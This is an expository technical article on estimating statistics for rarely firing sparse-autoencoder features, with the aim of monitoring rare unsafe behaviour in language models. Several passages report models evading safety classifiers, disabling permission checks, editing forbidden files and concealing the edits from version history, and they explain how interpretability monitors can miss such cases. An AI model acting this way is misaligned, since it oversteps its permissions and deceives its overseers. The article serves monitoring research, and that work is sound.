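# Estimating Statistics for Rarely Firing Features in Language Models

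## Dictionary features, rare firings and rare behaviors

Dictionary learning methods describe a neural network's internal state as a sum of a few simple parts drawn from a very large set. In a language model, these parts, called features, often match something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a bug in code, or secrecy. A feature fires on a piece of text when its strength there exceeds a threshold. Some features fire on every page, but others fire on fewer than one word in a million, so even a large sample of text yields only a handful of firings or none. That leaves little or no data for estimating how often such a feature fires, what fires alongside it, or how it affects the model's output. This matters for safety because the behaviors people most want to catch in an AI system are also rare.

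### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model takes in a long list of numbers, called activations, and adds something to it. Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret because one number often responds to several unrelated things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from two hypotheses that would explain this. The first is that the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations. The second, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than this space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If both hold, the directions for individual concepts can be found, but none of them lines up with a single number in the list.

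A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer network for finding those directions. It turns the activations $x$ on a token into one number per feature, and then rebuilds $x$ from those numbers:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat{x}=c+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder. It takes a weighted sum of the activations, using weights $e_i$ and an offset $b_i$ that belong to feature $i$, and ReLU replaces any negative result by zero. What remains is the strength of the feature on that token. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each strength by the feature's direction $d_i$ and adds everything up, together with a constant $c$. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small on average:

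$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength and is weighted by $\lambda$. Because of this penalty, training leaves most features at zero on most tokens.

Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the features together accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. With 300 active out of 34 million, the average feature fires on about one token in 110,000. Among the roughly 12 million features that fired at all in a test sample, the average is about one token in 40,000. A few very common features pull these averages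 up, so the typical feature fires even less often.

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it reads the input to one of the model's computing steps (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) and reproduces the step's output, whereas an SAE rebuilds the activations it reads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer version with about a hundred features active per token. Each feature reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. This design is useful because, on a given prompt and with the model's attention patterns frozen, one feature's direct influence on another is linear, equal to the first feature's strength times a weight. The difference between SAEs and transcoders hardly matters for counting firings, and "feature" here refers to the units of both, which some papers call latents.

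The definition of firing is partly a choice. With a plain ReLU, a feature fires whenever its activation is above zero. JumpReLU, described in *LangFIR* (2026), has a learned threshold $\theta$ and returns zero for anything below it. A TopK dictionary keeps only the K largest activations on each token, so whether a feature fires also depends on how strongly other features activate. Moving the threshold can change the kind of text being counted. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature were essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. Leaving out five weak firings barely affects the measured rate of a feature with millions of firings, but it cuts the rate of a feature with 20 by a quarter.

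### Firing rate, co-occurrence and effect

The firing rate is the probability that a feature fires on a random token from some named body of text. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) gives the usual estimate as a formula:

$$\mathrm{freq}(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[a_f(x_i)>\epsilon\right]$$

A feature's measured firing frequency is the fraction of $N$ text positions at which its strength $a_f$ exceeds a small threshold $\epsilon$ (here $10^{-6}$). The paper used the last token of each of 2,048 passages, so the smallest nonzero frequency it could measure was about one in two thousand. It had already filtered out features with near-zero firing. This is sensible for a study of steering, but the filter removes every feature that fires once in a million tokens.

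One can use a feature's firing rate to calculate how often a monitor on that feature will raise an alarm, and so how much checking the alarms will take. Anthropic describes such a monitor in its April 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those on which a chosen feature's peak strength fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A few hundred calibration transcripts are enough to estimate that cutoff roughly. Estimating a cutoff that only one in a million ordinary transcripts crosses requires millions of transcripts, or a way to extrapolate beyond the sample.

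Co-occurrence, when two features fire on the same token or in the same document, provides context. A feature for secrecy can fire on a spy novel, but it deserves a closer look when it fires together with a feature for system permissions during a coding job. Anthropic reports a similar case in which a model tried to add a flag that disables permission checks to a script, and a safety classifier blocked it. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation then fired while the model wrote a workaround, although its text mentioned none of these. How informative this is depends on the features' joint rate, meaning how often they fire together in ordinary coding work.

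The effect of a feature is the change in the model's output, or in another feature, when one removes or adds the feature. It can't be read from the feature's firing rate or strength. Templeton and colleagues had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then set each active feature to zero, one at a time. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers had one of the five largest effects on the answer, "Sacramento", but ranked only 70th in strength across the prompt. Three of the ten strongest features were among the ten with the largest effects. A feature that correlates with a behavior becomes a candidate cause if it also has an effect on that behavior, and measuring the effect by removal requires text on which the feature fires.

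### Why the rare end matters for safety

Suppose something happens once in a hundred million tokens on average. A sample of ten million tokens then contains 0.1 occurrences in expectation, and the chance that it contains none is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. A trillion tokens of use would contain about ten thousand occurrences. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of ten million tokens to identify "dead" features, meaning those that never fired, and classified about 65% of the features in their largest dictionary as dead. A feature that fires once in a hundred million tokens would most likely have been classified as dead too.

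A large provider can process a trillion tokens in about half an hour. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's model interfaces for developers were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October 2026. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) put the figure at about 22 billion one quarter earlier. Deployment is also large when measured in queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

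Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos Preview that, on a few occasions, earlier versions of the model did something they appeared to recognize as forbidden and then hid it. In one case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then made sure the changes would not appear in the version history. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Researchers who examined the episodes found features for concealment and strategic manipulation active alongside the relevant reasoning. A 24-hour round of testing before the model's internal release had missed the most concerning behaviors, which emerged only in monitored use. Anthropic attributes this partly to the rarity of many of the worst behaviors, which means that spotting them takes a large number of transcripts. In a later card,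 Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers, or launched subagents with permission checks off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

These rates are per transcript or per completion, while a feature's firing rate is usually per token, so comparing them requires a conversion. If a transcript had 10,000 tokens (a round number for illustration), one cover-up in a million transcripts would mean one per ten billion tokens. A sample of 100 million tokens would then hold ten thousand transcripts and have about a 1% chance of containing a cover-up.

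### Does a rare behavior have a rare feature?

Any plan to catch rare behaviors by studying rare features assumes that the one comes with the other. It may not.

A rare behavior can be a combination of common features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a dictionary that has no feature for New York City but could still specify it with "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". Similarly, a model that hid an edit from its overseer might use features for file permissions, for version control and for what a reviewer is likely to read. Each of these fires often in honest work, and only their conjunction would be rare. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives a reason to expect trouble with complex behaviors in particular. Many researchers identify "reasoning features" by comparing activations on text with and without reasoning. The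 paper tested such features and found that many are better explained as linguistic correlates, meaning phrases that accompany reasoning. It argues on theoretical grounds that the sparsity penalty favors a simple recurring cue over a behavior spread across many directions, even when the dictionary contains the right directions. The result is about reasoning and may not carry over unchanged to concealment, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject matter.

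The assumption also fails in the other direction, since most rare features are harmless. Templeton and colleagues show features for Rwanda and Amelia Earhart, and whether a rare concept gets a feature seems to depend largely on how often it appears in the training text, whether or not it is dangerous. Even a feature with an alarming name can fire for harmless reasons. Anthropic had to discard whole clusters of flagged transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character acted it out. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying.

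Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review the case against using a dictionary at all. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) built 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained one classifier on a model's raw activations and another on its SAE features. The SAE classifier did no better, even when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other, as happens with rare behaviors. Peng and colleagues conclude that SAEs are a weak tool for acting on a concept someone has already specified but a strong one for discovering concepts nobody thought to specify. This seems about right for rare behaviors. Once an overseer can name the behavior and has examples of it, a plain classifier is the baseline a dictionary should be compared with. The dictionary is more useful for behaviors nobody has thought to look for, where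 the only evidence may be a few firings of a feature with no record of earlier ones.

### A worked example, and the trouble with the plain fraction

In a hypothetical example, a lab runs a dictionary over a sample of 100 million tokens. Feature A seems to represent hiding an action from an overseer, and feature B seems to represent writing a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

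| | Tokens on which it fires | Observed fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 20 (in 4 documents) | 1 in 5 million |
| Feature B | 50,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| A and B together | 2 | 1 in 50 million |

The obvious estimate of a feature's firing rate is the fraction of sampled tokens on which it fired. This works well enough for B, but it gives a rate of zero to any feature that never fired in the sample, and so predicts no firings in a trillion tokens. A feature with a true rate of one in a hundred million has a 37% chance of never firing in this sample, yet it would fire about ten thousand times in a trillion tokens. For pairs of features, almost all the observed counts are zero. If about 300 features are active on each of the 20 tokens where A fired, A can have co-occurred with at most about 6,000 others. In a dictionary with 12 million live features, the observed fraction therefore puts A's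 co-occurrence rate at zero for at least 99.95% of them, whatever the true rates are.

When a feature fires only a few times, the plain fraction tends to overestimate its rate. Suppose a million features all have a true rate of exactly one in a hundred million. Chance alone will make their counts differ. In this sample, about 368,000 will never fire, another 368,000 will fire once, 184,000 will fire twice and 80,000 will fire three times or more. For the last group, the plain fraction is at least three times the true rate. Anyone who scans the list for features that fire unexpectedly often will pick from that group.

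Observed-to-expected ratios magnify the problem. If A and B fired independently, the number of tokens with both would average $20 \times 50{,}000 / 100{,}000{,}000 = 0.01$. The sample has 2, so the ratio is 200. One joint token would have given a ratio of 100, and none would have given 0. No sample with these totals can produce a ratio between 0 and 100, although the true ratio could be 3 or 30. Chance overlaps also produce large ratios. If the dictionary holds a million features as rare as A, all unconnected with B, about ten thousand will still share at least one token with B and show a ratio of 100 or more. For two features that each fire 20 times, a single shared token gives a ratio of 250,000, so ranking pairs by this ratio puts coincidences at the top.

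Even the counts of 20 and 2 overstate the evidence, because feature A's firings come from four documents, and a passage about hiding something tends to activate the feature on several tokens in a row. If both joint tokens are in the same document, the lab has observed only one event.

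## Which rare concepts get a feature, and how far that feature can be trusted

Feature A in the example above fired 20 times in 100 million tokens. Before a lab estimates anything from those 20 firings, it should know whether feature A stands for something in the model, or whether another training run would have produced a different feature instead. It should also know whether a concept this rare normally gets a feature. This section uses "concept" for something the model represents and "feature" for a unit of the dictionary, because the two often don't match one to one.

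### How common a concept has to be

The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained missed some of what Claude 3 Sonnet had learned. The model could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features that specifically represent a borough for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To find out what decides whether a concept gets a feature, researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Each concept had a one-word name with few other meanings, so a text search could estimate how often it appears in text like the dictionaries' training data. Elements that appear often in that text almost always had a feature, and elements that hardly appear did not. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. In all three dictionaries, a concept became more than 50% likely to have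 a feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of features that are not dead.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features | One over the live count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 in 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but it has features for concepts only about 11 times rarer, because so many of its features are dead. The share of concepts with a feature rises gradually, following an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of frequency, so some concepts well above the threshold have no feature and some below it do.

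Templeton and colleagues speculate about a link to Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item in a collection is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. Suppose a dictionary with $N$ live features covers the $N$ most common concepts. The rarest concept it covers then has frequency $c/N$, where $c$ is the fraction of tokens on which the most common concept occurs. Since $c$ is at most one, the threshold is at most $1/N$.

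If the pattern continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens will get its own feature only in a dictionary with on the order of a billion live features, about 85 times as many as the largest dictionary in the study. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the training data would have to grow in proportion. Assuming that number is 1,000, a once-in-a-billion concept would require a trillion tokens of general text, but far fewer from a subdomain where the concept is common.

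Whether a concept gets a feature depends on how often it appears in the dictionary's training text, which can be very different from how often a model performs the behavior. Novels and news reports describe people hiding things from their supervisors far more often than a coding agent hides things from its supervisors. A very rare behavior may therefore have a feature, although most of that feature's firings will come from text about the behavior. If a rare concept has no feature of its own, the dictionary may still express it through several common features jointly, as in the New York City example. The measurements cover nouns that a text search can find. Concealment has no single name to search for, so we can only guess where it falls relative to the threshold.

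### Why a feature is dead

A feature is called dead if it never fires in a given sample, which puts an upper limit on its rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. As calculated earlier, a feature with a rate of one in 100 million had a 90% chance of never firing in the study's 10 million tokens. The same formula, $e^{-rn}$ for a rate $r$ and $n$ tokens, gives 43% at one in 12 million and 0.005% at one in a million. One in 12 million is roughly the threshold for the largest dictionary, so a feature for a concept at that threshold, firing once per mention, had nearly an even chance of looking dead. A longer sample would have raised the live count and moved the threshold. Real firings also come in bursts, which makes a sample with no firings more likely than the formula implies.

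Rarity probably doesn't explain all of the dead features, because training can also break a feature. When the encoder's weighted sum for a ReLU feature is negative on every token, the feature outputs zero, and the gradient that would correct its weights is zero too. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) measured feature loss on synthetic data with 1,024 known directions in a 256-dimensional space. The dictionaries lost few features when the directions were independent, but a TopK dictionary lost over 95% of its features at typical sparsity settings when the directions overlapped strongly, with an expected cosine similarity of about 0.9. Rarity can't be the cause, because each sample used 16 of the 1,024 directions, which means the average direction was active in one sample in 64.

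This is an extreme case, because an overlap of 0.9 is far from the nearly perpendicular directions assumed in superposition, and the experiment didn't use the usual methods for reviving dead features. Still, it means that a list of dead features includes both rare and broken ones. Running the dictionary on more text, particularly text about the suspected concept, will eventually make a rare feature fire, but not a broken one.

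### What a larger dictionary finds

The threshold results come from three dictionaries on one model. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a theory of what happens as dictionaries grow. They rank concepts by frequency and assume a power law, so that the $i$th most common concept occurs with probability

$$p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}.$$

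Training then divides $N$ features among the concepts to minimize $\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$, where $n_i$ is the number of features concept $i$ gets and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that concept.

In the simplest case, a concept is either present or absent, one feature represents it perfectly, and a second feature adds nothing. The best dictionary of $N$ features then gives one to each of the $N$ most common concepts. The loss that a larger dictionary could still remove comes from the concepts beyond rank $N$, whose total probability shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. This matches the smooth power-law improvement that researchers see when they enlarge real dictionaries. Each added feature goes to the most common concept that doesn't have one yet, so larger dictionaries cover rarer concepts, which is what anyone looking for rare features would want.

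Other concepts vary along several dimensions. Michaud and colleagues take points on a circle as an example, and show that an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with more and more features, each of which fires on a narrower arc. They call such a concept a feature manifold. Suppose the loss on each concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it gets $n$ features. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts found still grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, common manifolds keep taking up new features, and the number of concepts found grows only as

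$$D(N)\propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a tenfold larger dictionary finds only five times as many concepts. A single such manifold can cause a large shortfall. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million features found about 3 million concepts.

We don't know whether real dictionaries are in this regime. To estimate $\alpha$, Michaud and colleagues looked at two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. On logarithmic axes, firing rate fell with rank at slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, from which they infer an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the slope as $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, which is outside the range the theory assumes and, if anything, on the harmless side. The threshold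 in Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't settle the question either, because it fell roughly as $1/N$, which the theory predicts both in the harmless case with $\alpha$ near zero and in the harmful case with $\beta$ near zero.

The evidence on $\beta$ is more reassuring. Hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions gave a $\beta$ of about 0.05 and could absorb at least 10,000 features each. When the points also varied in distance from the center, as they would if a concept can be more or less strongly present, the SAE stopped at about two features per dimension. If features piled up on common manifolds, many should point in almost the same direction as a neighbor, but few do in the Gemma Scope dictionaries. A massive pile-up therefore seems unlikely, but the number of live features is still best read as an upper limit on the number of concepts found.

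### The same data, a different seed

A feature that represents something in the model should reappear when training is repeated. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They used an algorithm to pair the features of two dictionaries so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They called a feature shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

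Two dictionaries of 32,768 features, trained from different seeds on the small open model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. On the larger Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia 160M, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in no other dictionary. Longer training increased the overlap. Larger dictionaries reduced it, which is a drawback of enlarging a dictionary to reach rare concepts. ReLU dictionaries with the older sparsity penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK dictionaries.

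The features that fired least often appeared in no other dictionary, and those that fired most often appeared in all nine. But many unshared features fired more often than some features shared by all nine, so a high firing rate doesn't guarantee that a feature will recur in other dictionaries. The experiment also provides little evidence about features that fire once in a million tokens. In a dictionary of 32,768 features with at least one active per token, the average feature fires at least once every 33,000 tokens.

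An unshared feature can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its firings with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its closest partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, often non-English ones, and pointed in a nearly unrelated direction. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one of several useful ways to divide up the activation space. The firing rate of an unshared feature is therefore a property of one dictionary, and another dictionary may contain no feature with that rate.

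Early dictionaries had a more serious problem with rare features. Researchers who trained SAEs on a one-layer language model in 2023 found that the firing rates fell into two groups, an ordinary one and a cluster of features that fired extremely rarely. The features in the rare cluster pointed in nearly the same direction, so they could not represent thousands of separate rare concepts. They seem to have been a by-product of training. A cluster like this would badly distort statistics on rare features, because its members tend to fire on the same few tokens and each pair would show an enormous observed-to-expected ratio. Michaud and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a more recent Gemma Scope dictionary. Between 10 and 100 features had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbor, and in each case that neighbor never fired in more than 250 million tokens.

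### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary can also make features rarer than their concept by dividing the concept among them, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. If the single feature fired once in 100,000 tokens and the eleven divided its firings evenly, each would fire about once in 1.1 million. Splitting is fairly harmless as long as one finds all the parts and counts the tokens on which at least one of them fires.

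*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a related failure that is harder to notice. A general feature stops firing on some of the cases it should cover, and a more specific feature takes over its role there. The paper reproduces this in a toy example with four concepts, each a direction at right angles to the others. Concept 0 is present in 25% of samples, and concepts 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each. When the concepts occur independently, an SAE with four features recovers all four perfectly. The failure appears when concept 1 still occurs in 5% of samples, but only in samples that also contain concept 0, much as every golden retriever is a dog.

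After this change, the SAE's feature for concept 0 fired only when concept 1 was absent. The feature for concept 1 still fired at the right times, but its decoder direction was the sum of the directions for concepts 0 and 1, so it represented both concepts.

This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. When both concepts are present, two separate features of strength 1 add 2 to the penalty. A single feature along the summed direction adds only $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$, the length of that direction, and reconstructs the sample equally well. Averaged over all samples, the penalty from these two features falls from $0.20\times1+0.05\times2=0.30$ to $0.20\times1+0.05\times1.41=0.27$. More training won't remove the problem, because the arrangement lowers the loss that the SAE is trained to minimize.

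The effect on the statistics is uneven:

| | True value | Measured from the features |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of concept 0 (general) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Rate of concept 1 (specific) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rate of both together | 0.05 | 0 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 4 | 0 |

The specific feature's rate is correct, and the general feature's rate is a fifth too low. The co-occurrence estimate is wrong because the two features never fire together, even though their concepts are as strongly linked as they can be. Effect estimates are also wrong, because removing the specific feature removes both concepts from the sample.

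When a rare, specific feature absorbs some of a general feature's firings, the general feature's measured rate barely changes. Suppose a general feature for concealment should fire 10,000 times in a sample, but a specific feature for hiding edits from the version history absorbs 20 of those firings. The general feature's measured rate is then only 0.2% too low, but a monitor on that feature would miss all 20 cases of the specific behavior.

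Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in real dictionaries. One Gemma Scope feature seems to detect tokens that start with the letter S, but it doesn't fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fires instead. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the model's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general feature's. But its activation is about five times as strong, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, the feature no longer affected the model's spelling answer.

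They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure counts only cases where the general feature doesn't fire at all and a single other feature clearly takes its place, so it probably underestimates the problem. The first-letter task is convenient because anyone can check the right answer, but nobody knows how often absorption affects concepts like concealment. Many specific concepts always come with a general one, however, so one should expect absorption there too.

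### Benchmarks with a known answer

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real language model, so tests of recovery use synthetic data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark with 16,384 known concepts in a 768-dimensional space. Their firing probabilities follow a power law, from 40% of samples for the most common concept to 0.05% for the rarest. About 34 concepts are active in each sample. About two thirds of the concepts form trees, in which a child can be active only when its parent is. The benchmark also includes correlations between concepts.

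The standard test trains dictionaries of only 4,096 features, fewer than the number of concepts in the data, because real dictionaries are also too small to cover every concept. It uses F1 to score each feature as a detector of its best-matching concept. F1 combines precision, the share of firings that are correct, with recall, the share of the concept's occurrences that the feature catches. The best architecture reached about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained with labels on the 4,096 most common concepts reached 0.974. The data satisfy every assumption behind dictionary learning by construction, so the shortfall comes from the SAEs and their training. The F1 score also leaves out concepts that no feature matches, so it overstates how well the dictionary captures rare concepts.

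*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) studies rare features directly and gives a reason why SAEs learn them slowly. The gradient that corrects a feature's direction is an average over samples, so a feature that is active with probability $\rho$ gets a correction proportional to $\rho$. Under plain gradient descent, a feature that fires once in a million samples takes at least 10,000 times as long to reach the same relative accuracy as one that fires once in a hundred. Under Adam, the optimizer most SAEs are trained with, it takes at least 100 times as long, which is the square root of the ratio for gradient descent. Both results assume that the algorithm already knows when each feature is active, so the real problem is harder.

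Their method, BeFOND, rescales the corrections so that the factor $\rho$ cancels. It also replaces the encoder with an iterative calculation in which overlapping features compete to explain each sample. Vafaii and colleagues compared it with other methods on SynthSAEBench data, this time with one feature available for each of the 16,384 concepts. The lower rows show single runs of standard architectures trained with recipes modified to revive or protect inactive features. The other rows average three seeds.

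| Method | F1, all concepts | F1, rarest quarter | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.326 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.445 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.546 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| ReLU | 0.641 | 0.524 | 149 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.783 | 0.824 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.970 | 0.952 | 0.3 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 0.683 | 0.585 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 0.849 | 0.729 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 0.835 | 0.846 | 495 |

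(BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. Matching pursuit selects features one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next.)

The standard architectures do considerably worse on the rarest quarter of concepts than overall. But modified training recipes raise JumpReLU from 0.187 to 0.729 and Matryoshka from 0.405 to 0.846, so most of the deficit comes from training. The dead features also suggest a training problem. Vafaii and colleagues tested on a million samples, in which even the rarest concept should appear about 500 times, yet half of the standard JumpReLU dictionary never fired. When they divided the concepts into fifths by frequency, BeFOND had the highest F1 in each fifth.

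A feature can have a low F1 even if its count is correct. For example, if a concept occurs 20 times, and its feature fires on 10 of those occurrences and 10 times on something else, the F1 is 0.5 but the count is still 20, so the errors can only be found by reading the firings.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tested a wider range of conditions, using 16 synthetic settings that combined four dictionary sizes, from 3,072 to 12,288 concepts, with four degrees of inequality between common and rare concepts. Existing SAEs did well when concepts were few and equally common, and much worse as the number of concepts and the inequality grew. Having more concepts could be enough to cause the decline, since even when all concepts were equally common, the average cosine similarity between a TopK dictionary's directions and the true ones fell from 0.98 at 3,072 concepts to 0.18 at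 12,288.

Choi and colleagues also took trained dictionaries and used direct optimization instead of the encoder to recalculate which features were active in each sample. For TopK with 3,072 concepts, this raised the correlation between estimated and true strengths from 0.86 to 0.95. At 12,288 concepts, the correlation was 0.02 before and after. Recalculating the activations helps when the dictionary's directions are right, but it can't correct wrong directions. Their method, ConSDL, uses direct optimization throughout training and recovered the true concepts almost perfectly in all 16 settings.

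The newer methods look promising, but the "rare" concepts in SynthSAEBench are still fairly common, appearing in one sample in 2,000. A training run of 200 million samples contains such a concept about 100,000 times, while a one-in-a-million concept would appear about 200 times. The rankings also depend on dictionary size. Matching pursuit does well in the table above, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it scored poorly with 4,096 features, where it used accidental overlaps between directions to improve its reconstruction without learning the concepts. Real dictionaries are also narrow relative to the number of concepts. On Gemma 2 activations, BeFOND beat the strongest conventional SAE at detecting concepts with a single feature by 1.5 percentage points at the largest size tested, but that comparison doesn't separate out rare concepts.

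### Checks before counting anything

The easiest check is to compare directions within the dictionary, which requires only its weights. If feature A's direction is nearly the same as the average direction of all the very rare features, it probably belongs to a cluster like the one in the early dictionaries, and its 20 firings provide no evidence about hiding things from overseers.

Checking recurrence across seeds takes more compute, since it requires training at least one more dictionary on the same data. The comparison again needs only weights, so it works even for a feature that has never fired. Paulo and Belrose found that matching each feature to its nearest neighbor in the other dictionary gives nearly the same share of matches as their one-to-one pairing. There is also some evidence that dictionaries that agree more across seeds are more accurate. Across the settings and methods that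 Choi and colleagues tested, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary and at 0.99 with recovery of the true feature strengths. However, these correlations compare whole dictionaries, so they are stronger evidence for trusting a reproducible method than for trusting a particular feature. A feature without a counterpart may still be useful as a lead, but the lab should report its rate as specific to that dictionary.

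Next, someone has to read the firings, including the weak ones. The usual scoring methods need more examples than a rare feature can supply. Paulo and Belrose used 100 passages on which a feature fires, and feature A has only four documents. A small blind test is still possible. One person writes a description of the feature from two of the documents. Another gets the other two, mixed with ten documents on similar subjects where the feature does not fire, and uses the description to find the two. A random guess would succeed once in 66 attempts. If the ten documents were chosen at random, the reader could succeed just by recognizing the topic. The blind test shows whether the text the feature fires on matches the description. It does not show whether the feature fires on all matching text, which Templeton and colleagues found harder to measure, partly because a description may be broader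 than the feature.

To detect absorption, the lab has to look at features that did not fire. It can list the general features whose descriptions fit feature A's 20 tokens, such as one for deception, and check which of them did not fire there. A missing activation is weak evidence by itself, because a general feature that fires on one token in a thousand would fire on an average of only 0.02 of the 20 tokens by chance. It suggests absorption when the text plainly contains the general concept. The lab can then train a linear classifier for the general concept and test whether feature A contains part of the classifier's direction, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short". A low cosine similarity doesn't rule this out, because 0.12 was enough in their case. If feature A has absorbed the general feature, the lab should count the general concept as present whenever either feature fires. In the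 toy example this gives $0.20+0.05=0.25$, the correct rate.

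## Counting firings and putting an interval on a firing rate

If feature A passes these checks, the lab still has to estimate its firing rate from 20 firings in 100 million tokens and say how far off that estimate could be. Before using any formula for the margin of error, the lab has to decide which activations count as firings and whether 20 tokens in four documents count as 20 independent observations.

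### Which activations count

Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features by how well the text matched the feature's description. Strong activations all matched well, and weaker ones matched less well. Weak activations may reflect uncertainty about whether the concept is present, or text about something related. They may also come from interference between overlapping directions, or the description may be slightly wrong. The reason matters for counting, because a lab would want to leave out interference but keep the uncertain cases. Templeton and colleagues also found that setting activations below a modest threshold to zero can improve the match without adding much reconstruction error.

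When a feature fires only 20 times, a person can read every firing, but the lab should set the threshold before anyone reads them. Otherwise the lab will tend to choose a threshold that keeps the firings it finds convincing.

Firing counts for BatchTopK dictionaries can also change when the text is shuffled. These dictionaries select activations across a whole batch during training, so whether a feature fires on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains. The paper addresses this by using a single threshold for all features, which is the smallest positive activation in each batch, averaged over many batches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the same approach.

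Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, gives each feature its own threshold instead. He ran a dictionary on 5 million tokens and set each feature's threshold so that the feature fired about as often as it had under BatchTopK. He then held the thresholds fixed and counted firings on 35 million tokens. This works well for his dictionary, which has 20,480 features with 64 active per token. The average feature fires once in 320 tokens, or about 15,600 times in the calibration text.

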